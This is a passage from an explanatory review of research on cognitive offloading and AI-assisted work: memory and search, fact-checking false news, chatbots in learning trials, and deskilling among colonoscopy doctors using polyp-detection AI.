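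The same paper reported that hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered trivia questions and then identified the colour of printed words as fast as they could, which takes longer when a word's meaning draws their attention. After hard questions, they were slower on words such as "Google" than on ordinary words.

The colour result did not replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, usually choosing the first one in each paper that had found an effect. For Sparrow's paper, that was the colour test. The effect size was 0.05 with 234 participants, compared with 0.37 in the original (zero means no effect). Chance could easily explain an effect that small. Eight of the 21 findings did not replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science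 research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

Sparrow objected that participants in the new version had memorised one six-digit number for a whole block of words, whereas hers had memorised a new number for every word. Camerer and colleagues had asked for the original materials beforehand and got no reply. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, went back to a new number for each word and used more current words, such as "WhatsApp". After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took 821 milliseconds on average for internet words and 825 for ordinary ones.

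But neither team repeated the memory experiments. Margondai and colleagues treat the whole 2011 paper as "lineage rather than evidence". That seems too harsh on the recall result, because later work supports the general idea. *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) describes clearly worse unaided recall when people unexpectedly lose a record they were counting on. In *Cognitive offloading reduces internal memory processing* (2026), adults and children aged 10 and 11 who expected to keep a written list recalled fewer words without it, and reported using fewer memorising strategies.

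When they had the list, the children did as well as the adults. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading* (2026) also found, across many memory experiments, that people's results differed less when they could use an aid. As with calculators, a test that allows the tool can hide who has the skill.

However, these studies concern saved records in general. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, pointed out that Sparrow's study had not involved the internet, and that writing the trivia in a notebook might have had the same effect. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) tried to measure the internet's own effect by pooling 35 comparisons from 22 articles. These comparisons mix brain activity, self-confidence and a study of whether people do better at reading exams on screen or on paper. For results labelled "cognitive measurement",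 the average effect was 0.56 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 1.28. These results are too mixed and uncertain to show that search engines weaken memory.

Forgetting a fact that takes five seconds to look up may do little harm, unless knowing it would have made the reader suspicious enough to check. For example, a rough idea of where the station is can make a driver suspicious of wrong directions.

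### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People might compensate for a poor memory by knowing how poor it is, but searching online seems to make that harder to judge. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues found that people who searched online for explanations mistook information on the internet for knowledge in their own heads.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. The effect remained when they controlled for how long people spent on the task and what they read. It also appeared when the search turned up nothing useful, so people were not just reporting what they had learned. In one experiment, people who had searched expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions, which they took as a sign of better answers.

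Four later experiments produced the same inflated confidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Reading a good explanation ought to raise a person's confidence a little, but both groups had read the same ones, so reading alone doesn't explain the difference. Gong and Yang's pooled results point the same way. In studies of people's confidence in their own memory and intelligence, the average effect was 0.91 standard deviations, although the plausible range of 0.23 to 1.59 leaves its size very uncertain.

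Overconfidence of this kind probably makes people check less, which would lower *c* in the formula for errors that get through. But the effect on checking is still a guess, because people's ratings of themselves don't show whether they would check. Fisher's result is also about searching, and we can't assume that asking a chatbot has an equally strong effect.

### Looking up false news

Aslett and colleagues tested what happens when people check the news. In their first experiment, they showed 3,006 Americans popular news articles less than 48 hours old and encouraged half of the participants to search online before judging each article. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at the same time, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer.

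Encouraging people to search raised the share of false or misleading articles they rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%. In three later experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. One reused articles from an earlier experiment three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to respond, and another used only articles about COVID-19. In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed people.

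| Experiment | False or misleading articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| Same design, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Same design, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| Separate groups, Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

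Searching made people more willing to believe both true and false articles. Whether that helps them depends on what share of the articles they look up is false. On the figures in the top row, searching adds more correct "true" ratings than wrong ones as long as less than about 56% of the articles are false. On the figures in the second row, the limit is about 23%. Most news people read online is true, which favours searching. But people presumably look up the stories they doubt, and those are more likely to be false.

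These experiments show that a check can make people accept an error, whereas the formula allowed only for checks that miss one. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called an article true changed their answer to false.

One reason for caution is that the fact-checkers' category included misleading articles as well as plainly false ones. A search may confirm the accurate parts of a misleading article, and a reader could then reasonably feel surer of it without noticing what was wrong. This would make the participants' mistake more understandable, but they would still believe the article.

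A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, had a better result. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and they also found the speakers less credible. Fact-checkers may have covered the claims in those videos better than they covered the articles that Aslett and colleagues chose. People who already doubted the videos may also have searched for reasons to reject them.

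### Why the search goes wrong

Aslett and colleagues think that many people run into "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little reliable information and plenty that is unreliable. Dubious sites copy one another's stories, so a false report can appear to have several independent sources. Reliable newspapers often ignore the story, and fact-checkers never check most false claims.

The browser records fit this explanation. When people searched for information about false articles, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considered unreliable. When they searched about true articles, 15% did. People whose results included a sizeable share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched. Since the researchers did not control which results people saw, something else about those people could explain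 the difference.

People who saw only very reliable sites were as likely to believe false articles as people who had not searched. If good search results were enough to correct a false belief, the people who saw them should have been less likely to believe the articles.

Search results depended heavily on the words people typed. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. The gap is partly due to the article itself appearing in the results, but without it the figures are still 57% and 18%.

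One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led readers mainly to people who believed the story.

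Avoiding headlines as search terms would not solve the whole problem. Only about 9% of searches were an exact headline or web address, so most searches that found unreliable sites probably used other words.

### Looking up the source instead

Many teachers recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page and opening new tabs to find out who is behind it. Nieman Lab, a journalism site based at Harvard, describes this kind of advice as searching "horizontally" and asks whether Aslett and colleagues' results undermine it.

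These results are a problem for advice that simply tells people to search. Someone who types a phrase from the article, such as "engineered famine," is looking for other pages that make the same claim. Lateral reading instead has the reader search for the website's name to find what outsiders have written about its owners and record. The experiments mostly tested what people do when encouraged to search, so they can't show how well people would do after a course in lateral reading.

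Some evidence suggests that knowing how to search matters. People who scored one standard deviation higher on digital literacy were 3.4 percentage points less likely to search using a false article's headline or web address. The difference is sizeable, since people do this in roughly one search in eleven. But the people compared already differed in many ways, so lessons might not make less digitally literate people search like more literate ones. Aslett and colleagues conclude that media literacy programmes should base their advice on strategies that researchers have tested.

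Lateral reading can also lead people to reject true stories, because it helps them judge the publisher, and unreliable publishers print true stories too. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources by 10.5 percentage points, probably because people found the same news elsewhere. A reader who looked up only the publisher would have had good reason to reject those articles. To avoid both believing false stories and rejecting true ones, people need to find out who published a story and then check whether sources they have reason to trust report the same thing. That takes longer and requires already knowing something about which sources deserve trust.

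### One answer instead of ten links

Search engines were moving away from lists of links before chatbots arrived. Fisher noted that Google often displays an answer in a box, so the user does not need to click a link. A chatbot goes further by combining material from many sources into a single explanation.

In a 2025 study described by Margondai and colleagues, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no help. Connectivity between brain areas was strongest in people who had no help, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used a chatbot. Chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from what they had just written.

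The study is small, and a comment published in 2026 documents problems with its analysis and reporting. Weaker brain connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. The failure to quote is easier to interpret, since people who barely remember an essay would find it hard to notice later that something in it was false, though they might have caught the error while reading the chatbot's draft.

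A list of links helps people check a claim by showing where information comes from. Someone who looks up the famine story can see, without opening a page, that no newspaper they know has reported it. With a single written answer, readers get that clue only if they look at its sources.

Yet many people in the experiments evidently made poor use of such clues. They saw unreliable sites in their results and still believed the story, and people who saw only reliable sites did no better than those who hadn't searched. A chatbot that leaves out unreliable sites and clearly labels false stories as false might help these readers more than ten links would. But they would then depend on the chatbot to choose good sources, and would be less likely to notice when it chose bad ones.

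A chatbot could still mislead someone whose question contains a false claim, such as "Why did the government engineer the famine?" If the answer assumes the claim is true, the reader gets a fluent explanation of something that never happened, without the unfamiliar website names in search results that might raise doubts.

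## Students and programmers who learned with AI

A chatbot that can answer a student's question can usually also do the student's homework, including the parts meant to give the student practice. It can also explain a step as many times as the student asks, which few teachers have time to do.

Since 2023, researchers have tested both possibilities in trials that let randomly chosen people learn with AI and then tested everyone without it. AI users did worse in some trials and better in others. Much of the difference in results seems to come from what learners asked the AI to do and how the comparison group spent the same time. Very few of the trials tested whether learners could tell when the AI was wrong.

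### Taking the AI away

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an on-screen assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got a correct answer. After about ten minutes, they removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The second trial repeated the first with better controls. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

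| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, after no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by asking the AI. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 25% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. If both groups started with the same share of such people, about 42 of them remained among the AI users. In the extreme case where all 42 scored zero on the test, the other AI users would have averaged about 74%, and the gap would disappear. Liu and colleagues acknowledged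 the problem and fixed it in the second trial by giving everyone easy fractions to solve beforehand, and the gap in that trial was 6 points instead of 16.

About half of the extra failures in each trial were problems that people skipped, although in the second trial the difference in skipping could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers and skipping wasn't penalized. People would probably try harder in an exam, but they might not when checking an AI's answer, since checking is often tedious and earns nothing extra. A loss of persistence could therefore lower *c*, the share of answers that people check, even if their skills were intact.

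Missed practice may explain part of the fractions results. The comparison group had just worked through about a dozen problems alone, and saw the solution whenever they got one wrong. AI users who copied the answers missed that practice, which would be closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. In the reading trial, lower effort seems a more likely explanation, because five practice questions can hardly teach an adult to read better.

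*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Unlike Liu's participants, they had something at stake, because both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others with only their notes and textbooks. The chatbot users scored 48% higher than the others in practice and 17% lower in the exam. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the chatbot raised the average practice mark from 28 to 42 out of 100 and lowered the average exam mark from 32 to 27.

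*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and employs Tamkin, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) This loss is much larger than the one in the Turkish trial, although both are reported as 17%. The Turkish figure is a share of the comparison group's mark, and the gap in that trial is only 5 percentage points.

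The programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They saved so little time partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Kosmyna's essay study points in the same direction, but it is too small and too disputed to add much weight.

### Asking for answers or for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

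| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
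| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI. The two people who pasted in the AI's code and then questioned it scored highest, but two is far too few to recommend the method.

The participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code took the longest and scored the lowest, perhaps because they were already struggling.

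Liu's second trial shows this problem more clearly. Of the people given an AI assistant, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 12% who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, but the comparison group, which had no AI help either, solved 77%. Since neither of these two groups used AI, it can hardly explain the 12-point difference between them. The difference probably reflects the kind of person who turns down an assistant, or chance, since only 37 people did so. Similar differences between people could explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, but so short and easy a test is a weak measure of ability.

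Random assignment shows that access to the AI lowered the average score, but not that someone who asked for answers would have learned more by asking for hints. To test that, researchers have to change what the AI offers or make users more aware of how they use it.

### Designs that keep learners practising

Bastani and colleagues tried the first approach. A third group of classes in the Turkish school used a tutor that ran on the same GPT-4 model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. In the practice sessions, these students averaged 64 out of 100, more than twice the comparison group's mark. In the exam, they did about as well as the comparison group, and the plausible range for the difference was from 3 points worse to 2 points better.

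The tutor prevented the loss, but it didn't teach students more than their notes and textbooks did. It also both withheld answers and worked from correct solutions, so the trial can't show which made the difference. Either would be difficult to guarantee outside a classroom, because a teacher has to write out the solutions and a student at home can get the answer from another chatbot.

Maier and colleagues left full answers available but showed people messages about how much help they had requested. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too 70% of the time without the messages and 56% of the time with them. The messages seem to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit, since about the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with or without them.

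On the test, people who used the AI with messages but no rewards averaged 67%, compared with 62% for people who had the AI with neither and 65% for people with no AI. So the messages brought AI users back to roughly the level of people without AI. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the researchers used one-sided tests. With ordinary two-sided tests, both the drop in requests for answers and the rise in scores would narrowly miss the usual standard of significance. Rewarding people with points for using less help made them consult the AI less often, but most of their remaining requests were for complete answers.

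Maier and colleagues also found no significant harm from AI access alone, but this result is compatible with Liu's. Based on the averages and spreads in Maier's paper, the plausible effect of access runs from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, which includes the 6-point loss in Liu's second trial. Access may also have done less harm in Maier's study because the assistant gave a full solution only when someone explicitly asked for it, and fewer than 40% of people with unrestricted access ever did. Participants also knew that a test without AI was coming.

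### Trials in which AI users learned more

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that ordinary ChatGPT improved learning. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI as well as the web and the library, and the rest could use everything except AI. The students knew that their performance affected their pay.

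Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher on another test a week later. The first test had only five multiple-choice questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. But the students who had used AI also wrote better essays a week later, without AI. They reported spending slightly less of their study time on writing and more on reading and looking things up, which may be why they remembered more.

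Gains faded for students who had the AI write for them. Only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, did this, and they had again chosen their own approach. Most of the others used ChatGPT mainly to explain things.

AI tutors could bring much larger gains in access. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate courses. The analysis covered 2,383 students. Tutored students took a pre-test, spent an hour with a tutor who knew which questions they had got wrong, and then took a different test of the same kind without help. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 points more than no tutoring, or nearly two extra correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well on the mathematics section and on both sections combined, but the results did not establish equivalence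 on the verbal section alone. One of the AI tutors that matched human tutoring cost about seven cents a session to run, compared with a typical $75 an hour for a human tutor.

The company Handshake AI ran this study and recruited students through Handshake's own platform. The researchers removed sessions with low effort, very fast answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. These exclusions make sense for measuring how well a tutor teaches, but they leave out many of the students most likely to let an AI do the work.

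Smaller studies also support using AI as a coach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), 274 people learned about as much from help written by ChatGPT as from help written by human tutors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The participants did the work themselves and the AI commented on it, unlike when a student asks a chatbot for the answer.

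The results look less contradictory once we consider what each comparison group was doing.

| Trial | What AI users had | How the comparison group spent the time | Difference on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions repeated | Correct answers on request | Same problems, no AI | −6 points |
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | Same problems, notes and textbooks | −5 |
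| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that withheld answers | Same problems, notes and textbooks | About 0 |
| Maier and colleagues | Answers only if explicitly requested | Same problems, no AI | −3 (could be chance) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant | Same tasks, by hand | −15 to −17 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Same topic, web and library | +7, then +4 a week later |
| Northcutt and colleagues | AI tutor | Watching unrelated videos | +6 |

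In the trials where AI users did worse, people learned by doing the exercises, and anyone who got the answers from the AI missed that practice. Contractor's students learned largely by reading about a new topic and asking questions, so an AI that wrote some of their essay could leave them more time to learn. Northcutt's trial shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than no study and roughly as good as an hour with a human tutor. Because its comparison group didn't study, it doesn't show that an hour with the AI is better than an hour alone with a book of practice questions.

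Knowing a subject helps people catch errors in it, so this kind of cheap tutoring could raise *d*, the chance that a check finds an error. Many people who now accept a chatbot's answer on statistics or law could never have afforded a tutor. But they would have to ask the chatbot to teach them, and people with a deadline often just want the answer.

Experience may also affect how much people learn from working with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may know enough to learn from a good draft, while juniors may just accept it. This would be a problem for professions that expect juniors to learn on the job, although one trial is limited evidence.

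### Effects over months and years

Nearly all of these tests took place within minutes of the AI session, and the longest delay was about a week. A drop of a few points after ten minutes could grow with years of daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear. It could also shrink as students learn which requests help them, or as teachers set more work in class.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is the closest thing to long-run evidence. It analysed millions of answers on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems that they could not, and accounted for supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. This fits the experiments with plain chatbots, and it comes from students doing their normal work.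 But the study did not assign students to use AI, so another change that affected the same kinds of problems could be responsible.

A trial lasting several years would be more conclusive, but its comparison group would have to avoid AI the whole time. Shen and Tamkin had trouble enforcing this even for an hour. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite clearer warnings. They solved the problem by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens, but no school could record its students' screens for years.

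### Noticing the AI's mistakes

Most of these trials gave learners few or no mistakes to catch. Liu's assistant was given the correct solutions, and Maier's team tested theirs until every number it gave was right. Someone who copied every answer from either assistant would have done well during practice, so the trials measured how people's skill changed but not whether they would have noticed an error.

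Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closer, because some of its questions tested debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Of the skills they tested, debugging matters most for supervising AI. A programmer whose assistant writes the code rarely needs to remember the exact command for starting a task, but when the program crashes or gives the wrong result, somebody has to work out why. If the programmer can't, they can only ask the AI to try again and hope the next version is right.

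The gap between the two groups was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Those who had the AI write everything ran into few or no errors. Bainbridge's plant operators lacked practice for the same reason. A better coding assistant would presumably give learners even fewer errors to practise on.

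The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group the ranking could easily change in a larger study. People answering a debugging question also know that there is an error to find. The question measures something close to *d*, but programmers at work have to decide for themselves whether to check code that seems to run.

The Turkish students had to make that decision because their plain chatbot was often wrong. Bastani and colleagues later asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of answers, and it made arithmetic mistakes in another 8%.

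Students evidently missed many of these errors. By the paper's estimates, chatbot users scored 36 points higher during practice than students who had only notes and textbooks on problems that the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. The students knew arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been checking the chatbot's answers, its arithmetic mistakes should have lowered their marks less than its faulty reasoning did. Both lowered marks about equally, which suggests that the students were copying. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students either could not detect the errors or would not make the effort.

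The students don't seem to have learned the chatbot's faulty methods, though. When it reasoned badly about a practice problem, its users did no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. People who copy an answer without reading the working can't pick up a wrong method from it. GPT-4 was much worse at mathematics in 2023 than current models are, so students today would see far fewer errors in this kind of work and have less reason to look for them.

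Learners were not good at judging their own progress either. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. Maier's messages changed how people used the AI, but did not detectably improve how well they predicted their own test scores or how closely their confidence matched which answers were right. Students who don't realize they learned nothing from an answer have little reason to go back and check it.

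The results of Northcutt's trial are more hopeful. Students answered practice problems written by their AI tutor and could press a button if they disagreed with its solution. They disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers from one small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Nobody checked how many of these complaints were justified, but students tended to dispute fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems human experts preferred, so they were probably reacting to real differences in quality. Unlike the students who copied, they had worked out their own answer to compare with the AI's.

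## Doctors who used AI to find polyps

Most professionals who now work with AI learned their jobs without it, so they could lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through a patient's large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them.

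Doctors overlook 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Nobody knows how many adenomas a given patient has, so hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

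The AI analyses the live video and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. If it marks normal tissue, the doctor can look again and reject the suggestion, but the doctor will find a polyp it missed only by searching the rest of the picture as carefully as they would without AI. Finding missed polyps takes nearly the same skill as working unaided, so losing that skill matters more here than it did with calculators.

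### Detection with the AI on

Doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it, at least in trials. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a meta-analysis with over 30,000 participants in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7% and cut the share of adenomas missed from 35.3% to 16.1%. The gain was much smaller for advanced growths, which doctors found in 12.7% of examinations with AI and 11.5% without it. AI also leads doctors to remove 39% more harmless polyps, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*.

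Experienced doctors seem to benefit least. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at hospitals that already had high detection rates. AI helped junior doctors there but did not significantly raise the overall rate. Another trial, described in AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, found no significant gain at expert centres treating people with an inherited cancer risk. Results from ordinary practice are also weaker than those from trials. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which AI did not improve detection.

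It is still unclear how many cancers doctors prevent by finding the extra polyps. HMP Global Learning Network reports on a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before AI was used. Other improvements between the two periods may have contributed to the drop.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared what the same doctors found without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The comparison covered roughly three months on either side of the change, leaving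 out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

| Period | AI | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors were probably missing mostly less dangerous growths. However, advanced adenomas are too rare for a small decline in their detection to show up.

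Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov add that doctors in that experiment also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. If so, the AI also made them worse at rejecting false alarms. Their letter was printed alongside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

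Forgetting is a less likely explanation. After the doctors started using AI, they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. Three months is too short for people with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like while doing that much work unaided. If the AI caused the fall, it probably changed how hard they looked, and "deskilling" may be the wrong word for that.

### Was it the AI?

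The study was observational, and the centres' workload also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result.

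The rise probably overstates the extra work, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones. But Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that the doctors were hurrying.

The mix of patients also changed. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for sex and age barely changed the result. But the researchers could not adjust for everything, and they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. People from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

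Rates fell at several centres and among most of the doctors, which the researchers told The Hospitalist points to a real change in behaviour. The suspension of screening affected all four centres at once, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest, as we would expect if those centres had been having an unusually good three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

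Another objection is that the headline result leaves out the examinations done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have been searching less carefully all the time, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

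In their reply to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the study compared 2,356 examinations that used it with 2,356 similar ones that didn't. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

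*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
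|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it by the time of the last test. That would reconcile these two studies, but it doesn't explain the Japanese one, in which doctors also worked both with and without AI and their performance did not decline. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

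The Norwegian and Polish results also conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a real fall of three or four points would fit both studies. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, a count of polyps of at least 5 mm might not have detected the problem.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) says that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a definite conclusion. The Polish result justifies running a better trial before concluding that AI makes doctors worse at their jobs.

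### Is the exchange worth it?

If the Polish effect is real and lasting, whether patients lose overall depends on how often the AI is on. If the detection rate rises by eight points when the AI is on, as in the pooled trials, and falls by six when it is off, a hospital's overall detection rate will be higher than it was before AI as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations.

Budzyń and colleagues, however, suspect that the trials overstate the benefit of AI. The doctors in the comparison groups may have been using AI on other patients and performing below their usual standard as a result. If they had already lost six points, the true gain from AI would be only two, and the hospital would need to use it in more than 75% of examinations for a net benefit.

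A hospital that always has the AI on would benefit overall in either case. Its patients would depend on the doctor's unaided skill mainly when the system failed or was poor at recognising a particular kind of growth. This may be true of sessile serrated lesions, which differ from ordinary adenomas but can also lead to cancer. Studies have had mixed results on whether AI helps doctors find these lesions, and the Polish detection rate didn't include them. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers agreed that any loss of skill could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

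### What pilots forget

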